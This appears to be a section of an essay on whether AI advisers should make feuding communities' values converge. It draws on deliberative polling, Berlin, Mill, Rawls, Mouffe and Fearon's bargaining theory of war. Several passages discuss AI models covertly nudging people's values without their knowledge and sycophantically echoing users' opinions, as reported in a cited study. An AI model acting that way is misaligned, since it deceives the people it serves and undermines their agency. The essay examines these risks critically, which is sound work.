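OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as built around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

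Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to deliberate convergence. In it, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

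林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default on political topics. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. OpenAI also promised in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to let anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz says that the 2026 revision left these "red line" principles unchanged. The promise covers what customers do with the models, so it would still apply if a government ordered a model to manipulate the two communities.

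The documents are statements of intent. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude but warns that Claude may not always live up to it, and 林 reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An adviser would face such a case if, during a tense week, it found a document proving an old expulsion.

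A commentary in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and security, raises a deeper objection. It calls Anthropic's constitution "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because the document treats the autonomous, rational individual as the basic unit of moral concern. If billions of people took advice from AI systems that always encouraged them to make up their own minds, they might converge on individualism without anyone arguing for it. A community that teaches deference to its elders could fairly call this a campaign against its values.

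Defenders of free deliberation can reply that the tests restrict the AI, and that a person may think things over and decide to obey the elders. This answers only part of the objection, because being asked to think it over already changes a person's relationship with the elders. But any AI that people consult will influence them to some degree. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes a dilemma: people may lose agency because complex decisions overwhelm them, or lose autonomy because someone else controls how AI presents their choices. He proposes AI that helps people seek the truth for themselves. His proposal favors a particular value, though one that people with very different religions and politics can share.

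### What happens when people deliberate

The American political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades testing what ordinary people think after a good chance to discuss an issue. In his *deliberative polls*, researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting, usually over a weekend. Participants receive briefing materials that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. They talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the same survey again in private. Nobody asks them to agree on a joint statement, so any agreement is a by-product of the discussion.

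The best-known recent example is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered American voters to a hotel near Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same questions without attending. Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn described the results in the *American Political Science Review* in 2021.

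Some of the changes were very large. Before the weekend, 79% of Republicans wanted to require undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work in the United States, and afterwards 40% did. Among Democrats, support for "baby bonds", a government savings account for every newborn child, fell from 62% to 21%. On many of the most divisive proposals, the two parties' supporters moved closer together. Their warmth towards each other also rose by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up about a year later, Fishkin and colleagues found that participants voted differently from the control group, and attributed the difference to greater political engagement.

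This is good evidence that a few days of discussion can narrow political disagreements without anyone engineering the result, but weaker evidence that discussion brings values closer together. A Democrat who turned against baby bonds may have learned something about their cost while still caring about poor children as much as before. The participants had also agreed to spend a weekend talking politics with strangers, which the most hostile people on each side might have refused to do.

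Other deliberative polls suggest that deliberation doesn't usually narrow disagreement. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn studied 21 of them, comparing opinions before and after small-group discussions across 2,601 group-issue pairs. On average, opinions within the groups became only very slightly more alike. Deliberation changed people's minds, but often without making them agree. America in One Room focused on questions that bitterly divided the parties, so its participants had more room to move together.

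Deliberation may matter more for how people see their opponents. In 2007, Fishkin and his colleagues held a deliberative poll in Omagh, a town in Northern Ireland where a bomb had killed 29 people nine years earlier. Catholic and Protestant parents discussed local education together. Afterwards, more of them thought people in the other community were trustworthy and open to reason. Neither group had to change its religion or its view of who should govern Northern Ireland.

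### Agreement about which values count

Even when deliberation doesn't lead to agreement, it can produce what the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call *meta-consensus*, which is agreement about the terms of a disagreement. They distinguish three forms of it in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006).

In the normative form, people recognize each other's values as legitimate even if they rank them differently. Both communities might accept that worship, ancestral memory and safety all count in deciding what happens on the hill, though one puts memory first and the other safety. In the epistemic form, people accept that the other side's factual beliefs are credible. They might agree, for instance, that a reasonable person could interpret the excavation either way. In the preference form, people agree on which options are under consideration and how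 those options relate to one another.

That last form can be defined precisely. Suppose everyone can arrange the options for the hill on the same line, from closing it to all pilgrims, through shared hours, to letting anyone in at any time. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Then, even if the people on the hill have completely different favourites, majority voting won't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the voter in the middle beats every other option.

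In 2013, Christian List, Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this with data from deliberative polls. After deliberating, participants' preferences came closer to being single-peaked, especially on issues that had received little public attention. Participants saw the choice in more similar terms, but they did not generally agree more about which option was best.

Normative meta-consensus is closer to what peace requires than a shared ranking of values. People who regard each other's reverence for the hill as legitimate can keep arguing about prayer hours without fighting. But people may have to change their values to reach it. Someone who thinks the other shrine is a blasphemy would have to give up part of that view, or at least stop treating it as a reason to ignore the people who pray there. An AI that tried to produce meta-consensus would therefore face the same four tests as one that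 tried to produce full agreement.

### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

Some people hope that with much more knowledge and time, humanity would agree about nearly everything important. If they are right, an AI could leave people free to deliberate and still expect their values to converge.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky built a proposal around this possibility in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In a simple case, Fred chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that knows this should give him box B. He wanted to extend the idea to cases where people misunderstand themselves or would change their minds after hearing better arguments.

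The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and it could predict them confidently. Yudkowsky also thought it should take less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. The proposal therefore does not assume that humanity would converge on everything, and the AI would do very little if people's extrapolated wishes rarely agreed.

Coherent extrapolated volition is only partly compatible with free deliberation. In its favour, it does not require the AI to change anyone's actual values. But the agreement exists only in the AI's prediction, and Habermas thought that people had to work out their common norms in real discussions. An AI that imposed shared hours on the hill because it predicted that both communities would eventually accept them would also go against OpenAI's instructions to its models.

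The phrase about growing up further together raises another problem. Two communities whose children had been raised together would probably agree more about the hill, but it isn't obvious why the opinions of these imaginary communities should bind the real ones, who grew up apart. If the AI chooses which conditions to imagine, its choice may determine how much agreement it finds.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues in detail that reflection would probably not lead people to agree. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. In a short summary, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people expect this so strongly that they think the future could well be close to ideal even if one person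 ruled the world.

Their optimism has some basis. Some quarrels that seem to be about values are really about facts, as parts of the dispute over the hill may be. In others, people share principles but misapply them, and would admit the mistake once someone pointed it out. Advanced AI could clear up many disagreements of both kinds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but think present agreement is misleading too. People with very different goals all favour health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these are useful for almost anything. They might stop agreeing once technology let them pursue their ultimate aims directly, as might the utilitarian and the Christian who both fight poverty today. People also have reasons to conform. Under heavy pressure from the American government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now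 disapprove of it.

They also compare moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot must still be close together after walking ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, which may be why people agree as much as they do today.

If two people start together and each takes *n* steps of equal length in random directions, the typical distance between them is √(2*n*) steps. After 10,000 steps it is about 141. If both are also drawn 1% of the way towards some common point before each step, the distance levels off at about 10 steps, however long they walk. A weak but steady pull is enough to keep them fairly close, so the comparison depends on whether anything would exert one.

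According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, makes convergence more likely. But the true morality might be so strange that people would not want to follow it. If believing a moral claim necessarily motivates people, they may avoid learning truths that would move them to give up what they love. If it doesn't necessarily motivate them, they might learn the truth and carry on as before.

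If there are no such facts, they see little reason why people who start from different intuitions should all reach the same conclusions. Ethics has too many of what they call free parameters, questions that evidence and logic leave open. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to decide which experiences are the most pleasant, including ones nobody has ever had. People who value several goods would have to decide how to trade them off. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give to simplicity and how far to let themselves drift from their present views.

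The argument is persuasive about the extremely demanding kind of agreement it addresses. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to make nearly the best possible use of the cosmos. The communities on the hill don't need to agree about the ideal form of pleasure. Even if there are no moral facts, their views might converge enough to stop the killing, because they have similar bodies, love their children and face the same practical problem of living next to each other. People who discuss their values also influence one another, unlike walkers who set off separately, though they may converge out of a wish to fit in.

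Another difficulty is that people may not want to reflect. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to use AI in the same way. Even people who heard the arguments might not be persuaded. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An AI that respects people's freedom to refuse can respond only with patience.

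If free reflection leads people to different views, an AI that got them all to agree would have to choose one of those views for them. This strengthens the objection to deliberate convergence. But anyone relying on deliberation to prevent conflict would then need another way to handle the remaining disagreements, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves put more hope in trade between people with different moral views.

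### Are the world's values converging already?

Since 1981, surveys have tracked what people say they value, though no one can observe what humanity would think after a million years of reflection. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart used the World Values Survey, which he founded, to argue that economic development changes values in a predictable direction. As countries industrialize, their people tend to become less religious and less deferential to traditional authority. As countries grow richer and more secure, their people tend to put more weight on self-expression, tolerance and political participation.

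Inglehart did not think that this change would simply merge cultures, though it can look like a world slowly coming to agree. In a study of 65 societies published in 2000, he and Wayne Baker found that countries with Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Islamic traditions remained distinct even after accounting for wealth. He and Pippa Norris later pointed out that rich countries were becoming more secular, but the world as a whole was becoming more religious because religious people had more children.

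In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether values were converging. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to measure how far countries differed on 40 values. The differences grew overall, and grew most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest of the world. But countries in the same region became more alike.

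The two findings are compatible. If all countries were moving in the same direction and the richest were moving fastest, the gaps would widen for a while and might close later. Forty years of data cannot show whether they will close. The study also compares national averages, which can diverge even if many individuals in different countries come to think alike.

A trend towards liberal values also wouldn't prove that free reflection leads to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest other explanations. Liberal values might have spread because the countries that held them happened to win the Second World War and the Cold War. They might suit an economy that depends on educated workers, in which case they could weaken once AI does the work. Or globalization might have rewarded people for conforming, because conformity made trade easier and war less likely. An AI that only helps people reason therefore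 can't assume from this history that they will come to agree, and it has to be prepared for the communities on the hill to understand each other perfectly and still want different things.

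## The case for protecting disagreement

Suppose the two communities come to understand each other perfectly and still want different things. Someone who relies on free deliberation has to accept this, perhaps with regret. People who hold the third view may see nothing to regret. They think that lasting disagreement about what matters is valuable, or that trying to end it destroys something valuable, and that an AI should leave it alone even if it could bring about agreement.

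The philosophers Isaiah Berlin, John Stuart Mill and John Rawls and the political theorist Chantal Mouffe each offer a different argument for protecting disagreement. People often treat these arguments as one, but they don't all protect the same thing, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

### Berlin on goods that conflict

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin argued that people pursue many good ends that cannot all be achieved together. Equality can conflict with liberty, and loyalty to friends with loyalty to the public. He called the opposing view monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, a monist thinks that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Berlin thought a society could permanently end conflicts between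 values only by giving up some of those values.

Suppose one community wants to keep a hill exactly as its ancestors left it, and another wants to welcome every pilgrim there. Remembrance and hospitality are both valuable, but more of one means less of the other. If an AI adviser got everyone to put hospitality first, the quarrel would end, but some of the remembrance would be lost.

Berlin also held that such goods have no common measure. Suppose the councils compare a plan that preserves the hill with a plan that opens it, and judge that neither is better. If the plans were equally good, a small improvement to the first, such as a better footpath, would make it the better plan. But the councils may still judge that neither is better, even with the better footpath. No scores could fit both judgments, because the first plan would have to score the same as the second both before and after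 the improvement. A sceptic can reply that one plan is better and the councils just don't know which.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies Berlin's view to AI. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks all of them, which is impossible if some goods have no common measure. An AI could instead keep a list of the options that no other option beats on every count. But to act, it has to pick one by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a human. An AI that tried to bring a whole population's values together would be making that choice for everyone. If Berlin is right, it often couldn't claim to have found the correct ranking.

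However, people don't have to disagree about goods just because there are many of them. Everyone on the hill could agree that remembrance and hospitality both matter, that they conflict, and that a particular compromise is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes the two issues, noting that a defence of toleration need not assume that many moral values exist. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* goes further and denies that incommensurable values give any reason for tolerating different ways of life. After all, if neither of two ways of life is better, a ruler who imposes one of them on everybody hasn't chosen the worse one.

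Berlin's defenders can answer that a single life has room for only a few goods. A hermit can't also bring up six children. If everyone made the same choice, nobody would have the goods they gave up. This is a good reason to want a variety of lives, but hermits and parents can admire each other, so it isn't by itself a reason to want disagreement.

Berlin's warning about certainty applies more directly to AI. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), a section of his last essay, he writes that monism, the belief in one true scheme of values, leads people to think that those who know the answers should command those who don't. He could think of no better excuse for despotism by an elite. By that reasoning, an AI that knew more than any human would have a stronger claim to command than Plato's philosopher-kings. But an AI could want people to agree for the sake of peace without being monist, much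 as a government can make everyone drive on the left without thinking that the left is better.

Berlin himself said in a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, that security and peace are among the goods that can be an adequate reason for controlling people. His argument therefore shows that deliberate convergence involves some loss of freedom, and one would have to weigh that loss against the deaths the convergence prevented.

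### Mill on error and experiment

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong. The opinion may be true, or it may contain a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the opinion is entirely false, people who never hear their own view challenged will hold that view as a prejudice and slowly forget what it means. He made a similar argument about conduct, that different ways of living are experiments and other people can learn from the results.

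Suppose that each of ten communities has a one-in-ten chance of making some terrible moral mistake. On average, one will make it, whether they decide separately or an AI leads them all to the same view. But the chance that all ten make it is one in ten billion if they decide separately, and one in ten if they all adopt the same view. With a single shared view, no community would be left to show the others that people can live differently. Real communities copy each other, so they are far less independent than this. Nearly every ancient society accepted slavery, for example. Still, an adviser that everyone consults would make them even less independent, and researchers have already measured some narrowing in what people write with the help of language models.

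Mill's argument supports protecting inquiry, but not necessarily every aim people have. He expected that as humanity improved, people would stop disputing more and more doctrines, and he thought this was on the whole a good thing. He regretted only that people would lose the benefit of defending their beliefs, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute. An AI might be an excellent substitute, because it could argue for an abandoned religion as ably as its priests had.

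It couldn't show what it is like to live by that religion, though. Some people have to keep living by it to show that, so Mill's argument gives a reason to preserve ways of life as well as arguments. But an experiment in living is useful only if people can see the results and stop. People have tried many times to drive the neighbours off the hill, so nobody needs to keep trying to show the rest of us what happens.

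Mill might have objected even to an AI that openly preached agreement. He disapproved of Mormon polygamy but opposed any crusade to suppress it, and suggested that its critics send missionaries instead. By this standard, the AI adviser could recommend shared prayer hours to both communities as long as it silenced nobody. But Mill also feared the pressure of prevailing opinion, which he thought could be as tyrannical as a government. An adviser that talks to every household every day is more like prevailing opinion than like the missionaries he had in mind.

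### Rawls on the results of free reason

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls listed several reasons why intelligent and fair-minded people disagree when they think freely. He called these reasons the *burdens of judgement*. The evidence on important questions is complicated and conflicting. People who accept the same evidence may weigh it differently. Moral concepts are vague. People's whole experience of life affects how they judge, and in a large modern society those experiences vary greatly. There are often good considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value.

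Rawls concluded that lasting disagreement is the normal result of free institutions. He called it *reasonable pluralism* when it is among people who reason well and are willing to deal fairly with one another. He also concluded that a society could stay united around a single religion or philosophy only by using state power oppressively. His example was the Inquisition, but he thought the same would be true of a society united around Kant's philosophy or utilitarianism.

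Rawls's claim is about people, whereas Berlin's is about values. Johannsen (2021) notes in *Species of Pluralism in Political Philosophy* that philosophers disagree about how the two are related. George Crowder has claimed that if there are many incommensurable values, reasonable people will disagree. Charles Larmore concedes only tentatively that the plurality of values might help explain reasonable disagreement. Someone who believes in one supreme good can reject Berlin's view and still accept that reasonable people will never agree on what that good is. This makes Rawls's argument easier than Berlin's for the two communities to accept, since each may be certain that its god is the only one.

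*Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement* (Larmore, 1994) describes the central liberal idea that political principles, because they are coercive, should be justifiable to everyone they bind and should rest as far as possible on a minimal morality that reasonable people share. Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. He contrasted this with a truce like the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when either side would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. If the two communities have an overlapping consensus on shared prayer hours, they will keep to them even after one grows large enough to take the hill.

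An overlapping consensus does require people to agree about some values. Rawls thought it could develop gradually, with people first accepting fair rules because they are tired of fighting, then seeing that the rules work, and finally adjusting their other beliefs where these conflict with the rules. This is value convergence, though it covers only politics and nobody has to engineer it.

### Could an AI unite people without force?

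Rawls was thinking of states that use police and prisons. An AI that talked patiently with millions of people might keep them united without either, and lasting unity would then no longer require oppressive state power. The principle Larmore describes doesn't settle whether an AI should do this, because it is about coercion and a conversation isn't coercive.

An AI might also lighten some of the burdens of judgement. It could sort through complicated evidence and point out where people were using a word in two senses. But it couldn't give a shepherd and a shopkeeper the same life, or make room on one hill for everything people want to do there. Rawls would therefore expect new disagreements to keep appearing, and the AI would have to keep working against them. A weak but steady pull could be enough, as with the two random walkers, and people might never notice it.

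Isaiah Berlin wrote that few governments have had much trouble getting their subjects to want what the government wanted. He added that despotism may not need force, because slaves may sincerely declare that they are free. If an AI can bring people's values closer together only because they don't know it is doing so, their unity rests on deception, even if nobody is forced. If they know about the AI's influence and can easily turn it off, many probably will, and their views will start to drift apart again.

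This reply has a gap. People might knowingly welcome the pull, as monks welcome the rule of their order, and I see nothing oppressive in that. But monks can leave, and they don't raise children in the monastery. If a government required every school to use the AI, that would be coercion after all, and Rawls's original argument would apply.

### Mouffe on enemies and adversaries

Mouffe thinks Rawls and Habermas both expect too much agreement. In her view, every political order favours some people over others and excludes some alternatives, so a consensus that seems reasonable to everyone usually conceals who loses from it. She takes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, the idea that politics always involves a division between "us" and "them". Schmitt thought this division made liberal democracy incoherent, but Mouffe thinks democracy can tame it.

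It does so by turning enemies into adversaries. People try to destroy an enemy, but they accept an adversary's right to defend his ideas even while they try to defeat him. Mouffe calls the first relationship antagonism and the second *agonism*, from the Greek word for a contest. She warns that if politics gives people no real choice between opposing programmes, they will express their hostility in other ways, such as ethnic hatred or religious extremism. An AI that smoothed over disagreements might therefore make violence more likely.

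There is some evidence for a mild version of this warning. Jae-Jae Spoon and Heike Klüver found in 2019 that European voters were more likely to leave mainstream parties when those parties' positions moved closer together. But these voters still disagreed with one another, and the parties had stopped offering them a choice. An AI that changed the voters' own values might not frustrate them in this way.

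Mouffe's claim that conflict is permanent is also no reason to preserve any particular conflict, including the one over the hill. Old conflicts can end even if new ones always replace them. European Catholics and Protestants, for example, once killed each other in enormous numbers and now rarely do. Turning an enemy into an adversary means changing people's values. Mouffe's adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they interpret these differently, and she compares a change of political identity to a conversion. An AI that followed her advice would have to bring people closer together on how to treat opponents while leaving them as far apart as before on most other things.

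### Designing AI for people who disagree

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, develop a similar position for AI. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

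Leibo and colleagues argue that conventions, norms and institutions hold societies together, and that people can follow these without agreeing about much else. Legislators can pass laws while disagreeing about almost everything. A person may obey a ruling because the court seems legitimate, because the police will enforce it, because the system benefits him, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues worry that AI systems that ignore moral diversity will provoke resistance and destabilize institutions. They want AI systems to know their context, let communities shape the systems' norms, keep adapting, and answer to many overlapping authorities.

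The comparison with geometry has limits. Whether people converge is a question of fact, as Leibo and colleagues accept, just as surveyors can measure whether a surface is flat. They point to disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. These can't refute the axiom, because nobody has observed people under ideal conditions. Planning for disagreement is still prudent, because building some unnecessary courts and parliaments would be a smaller mistake than planning for agreement that never comes, which may leave people with no peaceful way to settle their disputes.

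Leibo and colleagues are less convincing when they largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion. They still separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and an adviser on the hill needs to do the same. If it treated the land register as merely one community's view, it would give up its least intrusive method.

Some conservative AI researchers go further and argue that tensions between values help give life meaning. A curfew makes a child unhappy, but it also shows that somebody cares enough to set limits. An AI that removed every source of friction would remove such limits too. These researchers would rather have AI help communities keep their norms and work through their own disputes.

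Critics have replied that, taken literally, this would count against democracy, markets and mediation, all of which exist to resolve conflicts. The conservatives answer that they object to solutions that bypass the people in conflict, and that they don't think conflict is good in itself. That concern is reasonable, but it supports letting people reach agreement themselves, not preventing agreement. People can also value the tension between family and career without valuing the tension between two armed villages. Other critics doubt that the old norms could survive advanced AI at all. Communities that refused to adapt would lose resources to those that adapted, and stopping this might require an all-powerful world authority, which few conservatives want.

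Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that, in ordinary use, AI assistants trained on human ratings tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Such an assistant may seem to represent many views because it says different things to different people, but each person hears only their own view repeated. An elder from each community could consult it and go home more certain than before.

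One proposal is that an assistant should admit the limits of any view it expresses, say when other reasonable views conflict with the user's, and change its position only for good reasons. In a small test on disputed moral questions, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o, both models tended to shift towards the user's opinion and did poorly at revising their positions for good reasons. Newer models may do better. The test measured only what the models said, so it doesn't show whether hearing about other views would make an angry elder calmer or angrier.

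Disagreement can also disappear before anyone uses the system. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) use the term "perspectival homogenization" for the unjustified suppression of disagreement during an AI system's development. They argue that this can especially harm marginalized groups. Like Mill, they value disagreement largely for what people can learn from it, and they ask when it is useful enough to preserve.

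Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, adds that people may need a say in the categories an AI uses, even if its answers already reflect many views. In one project on the design of public spaces, participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. The participants' judgments were then combined by majority vote and used to train an image generator. People preferred its pictures to the original model's more often than not, but they often had no preference, and a choice between two pictures can't show why. An adviser could likewise describe both communities' opinions fairly and still call the hill a "heritage site". A believer might answer that it is the house of God, and that the adviser has taken a side before the discussion begins.

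### When the disagreement kills

Disagreement is much harder to defend when people are dying because of it. A pilgrim's widow could say that other people enjoy the benefits of moral variety while her family suffers the harm. None of the four arguments shows that those benefits outweigh her husband's death.

But all these authors would refuse to protect some things. Mill's limit was harm to others. He thought people should be free to write in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. He also excluded children and whole peoples he considered backward, and he thought it was legitimate to rule those peoples despotically if it improved them. An AI that decided for itself who was ready for freedom could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

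Berlin wanted absolute barriers against torture, punishment without trial and the massacre of minorities. He said people had to fight Nazi values, "by war if need be". He insisted that he was not a relativist, because he thought the number of genuine human values was limited and that people could understand one another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the first public obligation was to avoid extreme suffering.

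Rawls did not give equal standing to doctrines that would deny other people their basic freedoms, and he compared containing them to containing war and disease. For Mouffe, people who reject the basic institutions of democracy are not legitimate adversaries. Leibo and colleagues accept the condemnation of war crimes as a hard-won rule that protects coexistence, not as a timeless truth. The conservative researchers value rules and limits, so they have no reason to protect people who break them by killing.

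Inbari (2006), in *The Spectacles of Isaiah Berlin*, complains that liberals who make such exceptions are not really pluralists, since they want their own worldview to dominate. The complaint has some merit. If a community believes God has forbidden it to share the hill, almost everyone who offers to protect its disagreement will expect it to give up that belief, or at least not to act on it. But a rule that protected every aim equally would protect nobody, because some people aim to destroy everybody else's way of life. Berlin admired the philosopher Herder for condemning the Romans, who had wiped out whole cultures in Asia Minor. Valuing variety is therefore itself a reason to prevent war.

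These exceptions mostly allow people to stop violence, which is different from changing what violent people care about. The adviser could support policing the road, correct lies about the neighbours and argue openly for tolerance. Before it tried to make the hill matter less to anyone, it would have to show that the difference in values was causing the deaths and that nothing less intrusive would stop them. If it could show both, Berlin's own priorities would favour saving lives over preserving the disagreement.

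The hardest cases involve people who never hurt anyone themselves. Imagine a preacher who tells his congregation every week that the other shrine is an abomination. He has never called for violence, but every few years one of his listeners sets fire to the shrine. Mill's rule would let him give the sermon in his own temple but not to a mob at the shrine gate.

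## The case for settling conflicts without changing values

The preacher and the pilgrims he denounces will go on disagreeing, whatever the law allows him to say. On the fourth view, an AI should help the two communities find terms that both prefer to fighting, and then help them keep to those terms. It doesn't need to end their disagreement. This view draws on the theory that war is a failure of bargaining.

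In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides go to war when both would do better to agree beforehand on the division the war would eventually produce, and so avoid the deaths and expense.

### A deal that beats fighting

Suppose the hill is worth 100 to each community. If they fight, community A will win the whole hill with probability 0.6, and each side will lose 10 in the fighting. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A therefore prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 30, which means giving A less than 70. Fearon calls the settlements that give A between 50 and 70 the *bargaining range*.

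The range is 20 wide because the two sides' costs add up to 20. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of what is at stake, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. The balance of strength determines where the range lies, but a range exists as long as fighting costs both sides something.

This is true even if both sides care passionately. If the hill were worth 200 to each of them and war still cost 10, A would accept anything above 55% of it and B would concede up to 65%. They could still make a deal, though stronger feelings leave less room for mistakes.

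The economist Christopher Blattman argues in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* that most rivals find a deal. In the fifteen years before 1914, the European powers got through crises over Sudan, Bosnia and the Balkans without a general war. Hatred, injustice and poverty are also common among rivals who stay at peace, so Blattman doubts that they are the chief causes of war. But the peaceful cases show only that hatred is not enough to start a war. It might still make war more likely, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. The same could be true of value disagreement.

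### Overconfidence, secrets and bluffs

Now suppose A wrongly believes that it would win with probability 0.85. It expects 0.85 × 100 − 10 = 75 from war and demands at least that much. B judges the odds correctly and still won't go above 70, so they can't reach a deal, even though neither side's values have changed. If A had been less overconfident and believed 0.75, it would have accepted 65, and a deal would still have been possible.

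An AI could therefore prevent this war by persuading A's leaders to lower their estimate from 0.85 to just under 0.8, even if they remained somewhat too optimistic. *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (Williams, 2026) lists forecasting crises, scenario planning for negotiators, and monitoring ceasefires among the ways AI can support peacebuilding. But a system that predicts where violence will break out may not be able to convince generals that their army is weaker than they think, and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men may also choose an AI that flatters them.

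Who gets the forecast also matters, because an AI that gave it to only one side could make war more likely. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. According to Fearon, Japan had much better intelligence. It could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a boast, and proof might have given away the plan of attack.

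Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may not know how much the other dreads war. Suppose B is either fearful, and would concede up to 70 because war would harm it by 10, or tough, and would concede no more than 62 because war would harm it by only 2. If A demands 62, it gets a deal either way. If A demands 70, a fearful B will concede, but a tough B will fight, and war is worth only 50 to A. If A thinks B is more than 60% likely to be fearful, demanding 70 is better on average, so A may rationally accept an almost 40% risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is tough, because a fearful B would say the same.

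In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Governments that want their enemies to believe them often have to do something dangerous, such as mobilising troops.

An AI might offer a safer way to prove strength. Both communities could let a jointly controlled system inspect their armouries and publish an overall estimate without revealing where the weapons were. This is only an idea, and each side would have reasons to hide weapons from the inspector or show it fake ones. An inspection also couldn't measure how much suffering a community would endure before giving up.

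Fearon observes that if leaders disagreed about relative strength mainly because of secrets, a leader who met unexpected firmness should conclude that his enemy was stronger than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suggests that leaders may disagree more because war is hard to predict than because they have different information. If so, better analysis through AI forecasting could help even if neither side revealed anything.

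An AI that only strengthens one side's case, as Dmitriev's does for Russia, according to 24 Канал, may not help. If both sides have advisers like this, they may argue and bluff better without learning anything about each other.

### Promises nobody can enforce

Sometimes both sides know everything they need to know and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B did. A is then tempted to attack unless it has at least 65% of what is in dispute, and B is tempted unless A has at most 55%, so no division satisfies both.

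Monitoring could help by making surprise attacks harder. If cameras on the road gave each side enough warning to change A's chances to 0.65 and 0.55, neither side would gain by attacking as long as A had between 55 and 65.

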